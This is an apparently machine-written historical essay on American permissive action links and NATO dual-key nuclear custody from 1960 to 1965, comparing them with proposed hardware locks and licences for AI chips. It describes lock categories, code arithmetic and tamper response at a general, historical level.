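# Coded Locks and Shared Keys: What Permissive Action Links and NATO Dual-Key Arrangements Teach About Locks on AI Chips

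## Background: nuclear custody, coded locks and AI chips

A permissive action link (PAL) is a device in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s to weapons it kept in Europe for its NATO allies to use. It had already agreed to dual-key arrangements for some missiles, which could be fired only if two governments each performed a separate physical step. Researchers have recently proposed comparable devices for AI chips, the specialized processors on which companies train and run AI models. Some would stop a chip whose user lacks a valid permit, while others would divide the power to issue permits among several states.

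The nuclear locks addressed a conflict between American law, which required the United States to keep custody of the weapons, and NATO's war plans, which required allied crews to be able to fire them within minutes. By 1960 this conflict had become a practical problem at air bases in Western Europe.

### American custody, allied delivery

Custody means legal and physical possession of a weapon, as distinct from the ability to use it. The first American disputes over custody were domestic. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of all American nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces immediately objected. In 1947 a general complained that the services could be ready to use the bombs only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons", according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*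 (1978), a once-secret internal account. The commission's scientists replied that soldiers could not maintain such complicated devices. Under one compromise in the mid-1950s, the military held high-yield bombs at its own bases, while custodians acting for the commission kept the capsules, removable nuclear cores without which the bombs could not explode. The Pentagon did not win full custody of the weapons at its own sites until 1959.

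By then many of those sites were abroad. American planners relied on large numbers of nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe. In congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General Gavin put the Army's total requirement at 151,000 warheads, including 20,000 to support allies, and estimated that a field army might use 423 in one day of intense fighting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the weapons stored close to the forces that would deliver them. Where the United States lacked full control, their rules for 1956 also limited the stock to what American troops could remove quickly in an emergency. In November 1956 President Eisenhower approved the first thermonuclear weapons for such places, including Britain.

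All these weapons were for American forces. In December 1957 the NATO heads of government agreed in Paris to build up a stock of warheads for the allies' own forces as well. Under a scheme the Joint Chiefs had drawn up a month earlier, the United States would supply the warheads and the people who guarded and maintained them. The host country would build the storage sites, defend them from outside attack, house the Americans, and provide the aircraft, missiles and crews. This practice is now called nuclear sharing: allied forces train to deliver American weapons that stay in American custody.

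The scheme took this shape because of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress had revised in 1954. The revision let the Pentagon give allies the atomic information they needed for planning and training, but it did not let the president give them weapons in peacetime. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* (1962) passed on a staff study of what the law allowed. According to the study, the wording of the Act was "not definitive", but the executive branch accepted that Congress had meant to forbid any peacetime transfer to an ally except by treaty or by an agreement approved by a majority of both houses. Once hostilities began, the president could hand weapons over on whatever terms he thought the national defense required. General Maxwell Taylor warned Kennedy that the study had no official standing, so it is best read as a careful summary of how the government understood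 its powers.

According to the same study, the president would release the weapons to the American commander in Europe, who would transfer some of them to allied forces. Those forces would then use them as directed by NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), acting on the authority of the NATO council or the member governments. One American general held both posts, so the order would pass through fewer people than the list of posts suggests. The study added that nobody had ever officially defined how the council was supposed to reach a decision to use nuclear weapons.

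### Possession, ability, authority and veto

"Control" of a nuclear weapon can mean four things, and much of the argument in these years came from confusing them. Possession is custody, as defined above. Ability is the practical capacity to set the weapon off, which requires a trained crew, a way to deliver the weapon, and every part or code it needs. Authority is the right to order its use. A veto is the power to stop a use that someone else wants, and it may depend on a physical step or only on a promise.

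By 1960, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) had allowed those allies he judged capable to keep two aircraft per squadron on fifteen-minute alert. His rules permitted a few weapons to stay on or in the aircraft, so an American bomb could hang under an allied fighter-bomber while an American custodian stood beside the plane and an allied pilot waited close by.

| | Before the president releases the bomb | After the release |
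|---|---|---|
| Possession | The United States, through the custodian | The allied force |
| Ability | The allied crew has most of it; the custodian stands in the way | The allied crew |
| Authority | The president, who alone can release the bomb | SACEUR, on behalf of the NATO governments |
| Veto | The president, by withholding release; the ally, by keeping its pilot on the ground | The ally; the president only through his influence on SACEUR |

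The second row is the weak point. The Pentagon's test of custody was whether it would take "an act of force" to get at the weapon without permission. One armed sentry satisfied that test but might not be able to stop a determined squadron, and members of Congress noticed. At a hearing in February 1960, Representative Chet Holifield, acting chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, granted that a bomb under a parked aircraft was almost as secure as one in a guarded bunker. But he argued that American possession ended once the aircraft was in the air, and that the president had no power to allow that before an attack. Senator Clinton Anderson thought it ended sooner, because loading the bomb on an allied aircraft created joint custody, and that the law would have to change to permit this. The State and Defense Departments maintained that custody was intact throughout. The committee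 sent a group to Europe that autumn to see for itself.

Slow systems such as the Honest John rocket left time for a better safeguard than a sentry. The American custodian kept back a part of the weapon, either the capsule or, in newer designs with a sealed core, an arming plug, and inserted it only after a genuine order arrived. The Americans also applied this method to their own troops. As late as 1969, American custodians controlled access to the arming plugs of air-defense missiles inside the United States, because the National Guardsmen who manned more than half of the active batteries were not federal employees and could not legally have custody.

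The Department of Defense conceded that removing a vital part was impractical for the Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles, which had to launch at short notice, because nobody could put the part back in time. Control of these missiles depended on an agreement between governments and on an American officer's role in the launch.

A coded lock deals with this by withholding a code instead of a physical part. The weapon can be fully assembled and mounted under the wing of an allied aircraft, but the crew cannot arm it without a code held elsewhere. The lock therefore separates holding a device from using it. If possession changes hands through theft, seizure or a change in the ally's government, the ability to use the weapon need not go with it. The lock does not change who has authority over the weapon, but it gives the holder of the code a veto that no longer depends on a sentry.

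### AI chips and why they are a point of control

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most descend from graphics processors, which turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. Training a neural network means running data through it repeatedly and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. The processing power it uses is called compute.

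A single chip is too slow to train the largest AI models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in sustained training. One H100 would need about 800 years to reach the EU's threshold, while ten thousand working together without loss would need about a month. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into data centers with fast connections and very large supplies of electricity. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

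Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of those sold on the open market, with AMD and the big cloud companies' in-house designs some way behind. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the great majority of the advanced ones. To print the finest circuits, it depends on extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Newcomers are rare because each of these steps takes years of accumulated skill and huge capital investment.

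*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for controlling AI through its hardware because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply physical objects, and chips and operations can be counted. Data, algorithms and finished models don't have these properties to the same degree, since they are information and easy to copy. The concentration of the chip industry strengthens the argument. The paper notes that some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers watch has between 6 and 59.

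Governments already use this point of control at the moment of sale. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Export rules limit who may buy a chip, but they provide no way to check where it goes afterwards or what its owner does with it. A lock would fill that gap. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, presents a built-in off-switch largely as a defense against the theft and diversion of chips, because a thief would have the hardware but could not run it.

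A locked AI chip resembles an American bomb carried on an allied aircraft in that one party has the object and another keeps the information that makes it work. There are two large differences. First, the United States never sold the bomb, and the lock supplemented a sentry, a statute and a continuing claim of ownership. A buyer of chips owns them outright and keeps them in a building that the seller may never enter, so the lock would have to prevent unauthorized use with almost no other safeguards. Second, a bomb sits idle for its whole life if all goes well, while a chip earns its price by running every hour, so a lock that stays shut by mistake immediately costs the owner money.

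Time is a further constraint. Ansari rates hardware enforcement among the least mature of the mechanisms he surveys. He cites estimates that locked chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in use. He thinks the period in which so few firms dominate chipmaking may last only about that long.

### Who has compared the two

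Few authors have compared locks on AI chips to permissive action links in print. The clearest example is a short passage in Sastry and colleagues' paper. They describe a speculative scheme in which a chip would start a large job only after several parties had each signed it cryptographically. They defend the scheme by saying that "nuclear weapons use similar mechanisms, called permissive action links", which they define as systems that need several authorized people to unlock a weapon.

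The comparison to permissive action links is loose. A permissive action link keeps a weapon inert until the correct code is entered. Procedures may split the code between two people, but the lock itself only tests the code. The multiparty control that Sastry and colleagues had in mind is closer to a dual-key arrangement. Their nearest equivalent to a permissive action link is a proposal about a page earlier for a chip with a signed certificate that a regulator must renew, which they don't compare to nuclear weapons. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* repeated the nuclear comparison without adding to it. Belfield, a co-author of the 2024 paper, returned to multiparty control in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) and better described it as "akin to distributing a veto".

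RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses permissive action links when considering whether to share safety technology with a rival. It cites American contacts with the Soviet Union over the locks as an example of making an adversary safer for one's own benefit. That argument does not involve locks on chips.

Most designers of chip locks have drawn on models other than nuclear weapons locks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, likened its proposed operating licences for chips to the product keys that unlock commercial software. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips, describes an expiring licence and a component that would permanently disable the chip if someone broke in, but does not mention permissive action links.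 A longer treatment of the same idea, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), likens AI to nuclear technology only in its importance for international security. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) use the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants as their precedent. The devices remain proposals. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) contrasts the CNAS licence, which is still only an idea, with a software product that already blocks AI agents' credentials.

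A related comparison, between compute and uranium, is better developed, and Sastry and colleagues set it out in an appendix. Miners and mills turn ore into concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into fuel or weapons material. Similarly, factories turn silicon into chips, and training on those chips yields a model. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it. They draw a lesson about accounting, meaning registers, serial numbers and inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

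They also list where the comparison fails. Chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. A finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it with far less compute than its training took, whereas knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure how close the uranium is to weapons grade, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical trace in a data center that would tell them apart. If inspectors cannot tell from outside what a chip is doing, the check has to happen inside the chip, which makes locks a better comparison than uranium.

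## How the United States came to order coded locks, 1960 to 1962

### What the inspectors found

In November 1960, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sent a group led by Representative Holifield to Europe, where it visited fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went as a consultant. At one airfield he saw fighter-bombers marked with German Iron Crosses and loaded with American nuclear bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) reports that Agnew asked the young American soldier guarding them what he would do if the pilots ran out and started taking off without permission. The soldier was not sure. Agnew advised him to "shoot at those things and don't worry about it", meaning the bombs.

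Agnew told this story on film many years later, and his wording may have sharpened by then. But a State Department record from three months after the trip, *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, describes much the same arrangement. In it, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's new science adviser, described a base where two armed F-84F fighter-bombers stood ready to take off within five minutes. A fence surrounded the aircraft, with four guards outside it and one American serviceman inside. An American officer sat near a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner thought it clear that the pilots could leave with the bombs if they wanted to. He told Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state who was reviewing NATO policy for Kennedy, that the United States was breaking its own law. He said Holifield was "partly right" and that the administration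 should not treat him simply as an obstructor.

Physical keys had their own weakness. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who had spent six months studying nuclear weapons safety, told the same meeting that a congressman had found the American key to a two-key system hanging on a control-room wall.

The committee sent its report, which the Department of Defense's custody history quotes at length, to the new administration in early 1961. The members seriously doubted that the "limited possession" they had seen beside alert aircraft satisfied the Atomic Energy Act. They also felt deceived, because Pentagon witnesses had assured Congress when it amended the Act in 1958 that the nuclear components would stay apart from the aircraft and missiles. NATO's supreme commander nevertheless ordered the alert with loaded aircraft in January 1960, and nobody told the committee before the alert began that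 July. Holifield later said that custody had for all practical purposes passed to the allies, and that the Americans kept "just a token custody".

### Agnew's switch

During the trip Agnew proposed putting an electronic device on the weapon, "with a master control held by our own people", as Holifield recalled in a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). The device would not depend on a sentry's aim, and it would protect against seizure or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which allied officers acted against their own government. The committee took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, one of whose members had been on the tour, and the weapons laboratories began work immediately.

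In its *75th History Highlights* (2024), Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the lock, dates its introduction to 1960. That date can hardly refer to a finished product, because in July 1961 Stern still thought an electronic version was years away, and in May 1962 Wiesner described the available equipment as "development quality hardware".

A second source of the idea was the "go" signal for American bombers already in the air. Stern told Acheson that the signal included something, which censors have since deleted from the record, without which some newer bombs would not work. He thought the same principle could serve in Europe. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the meeting, also wanted to give the host country a code, so that a launch would require two codes. After Acheson left, his colleagues heard that engineers could build a control that needed signals from NATO's commander,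 the United States and the host country. Officials therefore knew in early 1961 that a coded lock could give several governments a veto, but none of the options that Kennedy received the following year included an allied code.

### From the freeze to the first order

On 20 May 1961 Kennedy stopped further shipments of weapons intended for allied forces but let those for American forces continue. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says he did so because he worried about the weapons' security, and that he and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, kept the halt in place until plans for locks were under way. The Pentagon's history links the halt to a review of NATO strategy instead. Both explanations fit how the halt ended, since Kennedy authorized new shipments and ordered work on the locks in the same memorandum, on 10 April 1962.

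The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw no need for a lock. In a mid-1961 paper, they called custody, control and security satisfactory, according to National Security Archive notes reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. John Pender, a State Department official, read the paper alongside a proposal by Stern for mechanical and electronic locks. He doubted that Stern's device would end the dispute with Congress. A lock could not prevent anyone from seizing a weapon, he argued, although it "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure". His point was legally sound, since the Act forbade foreign possession of even a locked weapon.

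The Chiefs' paper troubled Pender more. It left him feeling that units in the field would fire their weapons when and how they saw fit, without waiting for the president. If he was right, American units were a danger as well as allied ones. That autumn, during the Berlin crisis, a task force under General Earle Partridge examined the weapons in Europe. It found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but recommended steps to prevent seizure of those assigned to allies. It also reported that "permissive links", as officials then called the locks, would strengthen control.

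Kennedy's order of April 1962 did not make clear which weapons should get locks. In one paragraph, he called for locks on weapons that supported allied forces. In another, he demanded "maximum effort as a matter of urgency" to install them in weapons deployed abroad, which would include those of American units. He asked Wiesner to work out what the possible programs would cost and how long each would take.

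### Wiesner's memorandum

Wiesner answered on 29 May 1962, and his paper survives as an attachment to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four purposes a lock might serve, in order of increasing technical difficulty. The first was to stop a single "psychotic" from setting off a weapon. The second was to satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control. The third was to keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during high tension or combat. The fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had taken it by force.

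He considered what the best equipment the Atomic Energy Commission could offer would achieve, without choosing among these aims. Existing safeguards gave some protection against a deranged individual, and he thought the locks would make that protection "probably decisive". He thought they would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by the troops who held the weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying they would prevent it. He left the legal and political question outside his review. He believed full protection against seizure would have to wait until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

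The device was therefore poorly suited to its original purpose. The committee had wanted it because of unstable governments, mutinous officers and a law about possession, but Wiesner claimed the least for it on these points. He was most confident about its value against a lone madman, a threat against which the weapons already had some protection.

The equipment was uneven as well. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened to a preset number. Other weapons would get combination locks or safes that kept an arming plug out of reach, some only until something better was ready. The program had no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon meant for use near the front.

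The Atomic Energy Commission supplied estimates for five programs. All assumed a crash effort, with costs in millions of dollars.

| Weapons that would get locks | Installation complete | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert, four per squadron | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| All weapons for allied NATO forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
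| All weapons for allied NATO forces, including those British systems | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| All of these, and American weapons committed to NATO, except on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| All of these, and American weapons in Britain and for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Locking the American forces' weapons as well as those of every allied force would add $13.2 million and eight months. More than half the cost of the largest program therefore came from weapons that no ally was supposed to touch. Wiesner considered even that cost relatively small. He wrote that all five programs were technically possible, so the president could decide on policy grounds alone.

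### Kennedy's choice

Eight days later, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, a presidential directive dated 6 June 1962. It committed the government to buying locks for all weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", for both American and allied forces. This was the largest of the five programs. Kennedy told the secretary of defense to draw up a schedule for installing the locks, and to consult the secretary of state on the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies. He also ordered urgent research into more capable locks.

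He did not explain in the directive why American weapons needed locks, but the surrounding papers suggest two reasons. The first is that some officials distrusted American commanders as well as allied ones. Wiesner had written of unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces", and Acheson's 1961 review had urged that local commanders be ordered not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defense, without authority from the president or someone he had empowered. The second reason was diplomatic. White House, State Department and Pentagon representatives had told the committee that the United States must follow a principle of uniformity in its nuclear plans. The government had already applied this principle when it decided not to give two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons to allied aircraft on alert and then also took them away from American alert units, which somewhat weakened American forces.

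Fitting locks only to allied weapons would have signaled to each allied government that Washington distrusted its troops in particular. If American weapons had locks too, officials could present the locks as a general rule for nuclear weapons in Europe. Either reason would have been enough to justify the wider program, and no document establishes which one persuaded Kennedy.

### The closed hearing of September 1962

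Members of the committee had attacked the principle of uniformity in a letter to Kennedy on 14 May, before Wiesner had finished his memorandum. They raised the issue again on 18 September when they questioned General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who was about to leave for Paris as NATO's supreme commander. By then the administration had asked Congress for $23.3 million, almost exactly the price of the largest program.

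Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee supported the locks but that the administration had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He saw no need for them on American ships or on weapons entirely in American hands, where they might cause delay. He wanted them used selectively, as a defense against saboteurs and spies, and he wanted some operating experience before the government put them on everything. His surprise is a little hard to reconcile with the committee's own report, which, according to the Pentagon's summary, had recommended a lock on "all weapons in NATO Europe". The members may have been thinking only of weapons meant for allies, or the summary may be imprecise. In either case, the plan to include carriers went beyond the committee's recommendation.

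Lemnitzer agreed that the locks had a use in some places, but he feared that a device "hurried through" could in effect disarm his own side. He said communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, and an American unit might be unable to use its weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or a radio link had failed. Holifield had seen grounds for this concern himself at one base, where the inspectors found that contact with the supreme commander in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines. Lemnitzer replied that new systems would be working before the end of the year.

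Wiesner had dealt with the same objection in his May memorandum. He wrote that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, and that the real difficulty was getting the number to the unit. Any level of command could hold the number, and wherever headquarters could transmit an order to fire, it could transmit the number too. If necessary, the president could release the number to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready as one without a lock.

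The first part of this answer is strong. A unit that cannot receive a number probably cannot receive an order either, so the lock hinders it little unless its commander has advance permission to fire or intends to fire without permission. Releasing the number early is a weaker solution, because headquarters would have to do it before an attack cut the lines. That means releasing it during a period of high tension, one of the conditions in which Wiesner wanted the lock to restrain troops. Once the custodian had the number, control would again depend on one American beside an aircraft. Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that commanders always faced this dilemma between adequate control and enough responsiveness and flexibility.

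Lemnitzer agreed with the committee that the United States did not have to treat all its allies alike. He said he had helped to draft the NATO treaty, and that it relied on each member providing what it could best provide. If every member had provided the same forces, the alliance would have had fifteen strategic air forces. Holifield added a legal argument. Congress had required a set period to review each nuclear cooperation agreement on its merits, he said, and selling Britain a submarine created no duty to sell one to Italy. This was a good argument about which weapons an ally should receive, but it was weaker against uniform locks, because a restriction that the United States accepts for its own troops gives the allies no additional weapon or secret.

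### How long installation took

The Atomic Energy Commission originally expected to need a year for the smallest program of locks and until August 1964 for the one that Kennedy chose. Some accounts nevertheless say the locks were in place within months of his order. On 22 March 1963, nine months after the order, the government raised the work to the highest national priority, according to the title of the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). A modified installation schedule sent with the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) in July 1964 listed requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966.

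In June 1965, when President Johnson approved the next plan for weapons overseas, he directed that locks go into weapons for both allied and American forces "at the earliest practicable date", starting with those on quick alert. So three years after Kennedy's order, the work was at best partly done. Johnson's instruction applied only to NATO commands in continental Europe, while the program Kennedy chose had included weapons in Britain and on carriers.

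Meanwhile, the number of American nuclear weapons in Western Europe kept growing. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told NATO ministers in May 1965 that there were more than 5,900, and that about 1,800 more would arrive within a year. The Department of Defense said this would bring the total to about twice what it had been in January 1961, shortly after Agnew spoke to the sentry.

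## How the nuclear locks work

The United States has published the purpose of its nuclear locks, the length of their codes and a good deal about how crews handle them, but it keeps the mechanisms secret. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on the safety and control of current weapons, defines a permissive action link only by what it prevents. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) pieced together what he could from library books, laboratory reports and government papers. He is a computer security researcher who never held a clearance, and he ended by admitting, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work". The code lengths and lock categories come from official papers and the writings of former officials, while most accounts of what happens inside a modern lock are inferences by outsiders.

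### Picking a lock and bypassing it

Someone can defeat a coded lock by picking it, which means finding the code, or by bypassing it, as a burglar bypasses a locked door by climbing through a window. Bypassing a nuclear weapon's lock would mean arming the weapon without unlocking it.

Designers thought from the start that bypass would be harder to prevent than picking. They could make picking as difficult as they liked, because each extra digit multiplies the number of possible codes by ten, but a longer code does not make a bypass any harder. Whether a bypass succeeds depends on the attacker's skill and tools, which the designer cannot know in advance, and on time, which a thief has plenty of once the weapon is somewhere the owner cannot reach.

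The best evidence for how the first locks worked is a declassified January 1961 memorandum by Harold Agnew, which describes a prototype. A small coded receiver would sit in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, with a cable running to a socket on the outside. The receiver would interrupt circuits needed to arm the weapon until it received the right code through the socket. The protection came mostly from the receiver's position, since anyone bypassing it would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together.

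### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

The laboratories built several generations of locks. *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 1997) lists them by category, and *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) identifies which ones limited the number of attempts to enter the code.

| Lock | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits, depending on the account | Blocks a circuit or access to a part; unlimited tries; some versions let two people hold half the code each |
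| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code; unlimited tries |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; the crew can enter the code from the cockpit, relock the weapon or change its code; later models limit tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Locks up after a limited number of wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several different codes, including codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
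| Category F | 12 digits | Like category D, with a longer code |

The published lists have no category E. Many accounts leave out category C, which may have been only a late model of category B. Elliott dates categories D and F to the 1980s, but engineers originally designed category D for the warhead of the Lance missile, which the US Army fielded in the early 1970s.

Category B made it possible to enter the code from the cockpit, so a bomb on an alert aircraft could stay locked through takeoff and the crew could receive the code by radio once airborne. The B-1 bomber, when it had a nuclear role, lacked the necessary connection, so its crew had to unlock the bombs before takeoff. A second coded switch then prevented the crew from releasing them without another code.

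Changing a code, or rekeying, is necessary because codes do not stay secret forever. If a government unlocks some weapons during a crisis that then passes, many people will have seen the codes. Maintenance can also expose codes, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook. A technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code, so giving every weapon the same code would have been reckless. But giving each weapon its own code would have meant sending thousands of codes in a war. The compromise was the group code, which a small batch of weapons shares.

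Groups of weapons became more important when American strategy moved away from a single all-out strike and presidents wanted to be able to release only some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany. A category D lock holds six unlock codes, any of which will open it. The same weapon can therefore belong to several groups, and one short message can unlock whichever group the president chooses. Some locks also accept a training code, which makes the lock respond as if it had opened while it stays shut, so crews can rehearse the whole procedure without learning a real code.

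### The arithmetic of guessing

If a code has *n* random digits and a thief tries *k* different codes, the chance of success is *k*/10ⁿ. The number of tries real locks allow is not public, so the table uses an assumed limit of ten. For locks without a limit, it uses an assumed rate of one try every five seconds.

| What the thief has to guess | Possible codes | Chance in ten tries | Time to try every code |
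|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of a 4-digit code | 100 | 1 in 10 | 8 minutes |
| A 4-digit code | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 14 hours |
| A 6-digit code | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 58 days |
| A 12-digit code | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | about 160,000 years |

The security of a short code depends almost entirely on the limit on tries. A thief could open a four-digit lock in less than a day if there were no limit, but would probably fail if there were one. Elliott explains that the designers of the early locks without a limit assumed that the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands. A rogue officer at a guarded base would not have 14 undisturbed hours to try codes.

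Accepting more than one code makes a lock more convenient but somewhat easier to guess. If any of six six-digit codes will open a lock, ten guesses have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success, compared with 1 in 100,000 if only one code works. Using twelve digits more than makes up for this. Twelve is also about the maximum, because *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the weapons laboratories found people could not use longer codes under battlefield conditions.

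In the simplest form of split knowledge, two people each hold part of a code so that neither can open the lock alone. The first row of the table shows the weakness of this method. If the code is 7305, and one officer knows 73 while another knows 05, each is a hundred times more likely than an outsider to guess the full code.

Splitting the code by addition removes this weakness. One officer receives a random number, say 2918, and the other receives the code minus that number, 4387. Adding the two gives the code, 7305. Neither number alone reveals anything about the code, so an officer who turns traitor would still have to consider all 10,000 possible codes. But if either officer dies, the code is lost. In 1979 the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a more flexible method, called secret sharing. In its simplest version, the code is the point where a secret line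 crosses an axis, and each officer knows one other point on the line. Any two officers can draw the line and find the code, even if all the others have died, but one officer alone cannot.

### Why interference had to disable the weapon

A strong casing only delays someone trying to bypass the lock. A bank vault can rely on thick steel because the alarm brings the police before the thief gets through. But if a hostile army has captured a weapon, or an ally's government has seized it, nobody may be coming to recover it, and the casing would protect it only until its new holders found the right tools.

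The early locks were attached to a weapon's circuits, and designers soon saw that a competent technician could bypass them. They moved the locks deep inside the weapon, so that an intruder could reach them only by dismantling the weapon he hoped to use intact. They also put misleading markings on some locks so that nobody could tell what the part did without the manual. This protection was weak because a thief might steal the manual too.

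The more important step was tamper response, which disables a device when someone tries to get around its lock. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began to work on it in 1961, and by 1964 they had shown that it was feasible. Jerome Wiesner had advised Kennedy in 1962 that full protection against seizure required it. In weapons with category D and F locks, interference with the lock or too many wrong codes leaves the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it. Even a thief with plenty of time therefore cannot learn from a failed attempt and try again on the same weapon.

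A thief who fails with one weapon could still try another. *Nuclear Command and Control* notes that designers assumed a renegade government would willingly sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. The lock's response to tampering therefore has to succeed every time, even against people who have studied earlier failures. The chapter quotes a very ambitious standard that experts believed the locks had met. Under that standard, only the code has to stay secret, because a thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory would still fail to detonate it without the code.

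Outsiders cannot check how well the locks resist bypass, because no test results are public. Bellovin found that the early locks could be bypassed with difficulty, but that category F locks apparently cannot be. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) more cautiously states that coded devices "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. A long delay may be enough, since it gives the owner time to recover or destroy the weapon.

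Another approach would need no barrier against a bypass. The weapon could store some information it needs in encrypted form, with the code as the decryption key, so an intruder who got past the lock would still lack that information. Bellovin considered several versions of this idea but found no published evidence that any weapon works this way. He found hints in his sources that the locks instead interrupt an electrical path, as Agnew's prototype did, behind a skin that detects intrusion.

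A saboteur who could never fire a weapon might still disable it by deliberately triggering its tamper response. The Department of Energy's current order on this work, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), calls this danger "denial of authorized use". The definition includes acts that only make a weapon seem faulty, since a commander who distrusts a weapon may not use it. Designers have to make the barrier sensitive enough to detect a careful intruder, yet tolerant enough to survive rough handling and enemy attack.

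### Protection against accidents is a separate problem

The locks are different from the devices that stop a weapon from exploding in a crash or a fire, though people often confuse the two. Elliott classes those devices as safety features, which deal with accidents, and the locks as control features, which deal with deliberate misuse. Sandoval, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Weapons Physical Protection Principles*, make the same distinction and put guards, fences and other barriers to access in a separate category, physical protection.

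Coded locks do little for safety, as two accidents show. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Both times, conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A coded lock could not have prevented the contamination, though Elliott thinks that explosives less sensitive to shock and heat would have.

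The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon in normal conditions have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating prematurely in its lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. To meet these limits, designers surround the critical components with a barrier against stray electricity. The gateways through it, called strong links, open only in response to a complicated pattern of pulses that is very unlikely to occur naturally. Other components, called weak links, fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way. If each of two strong links had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given accident, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one in a million such accidents on average.

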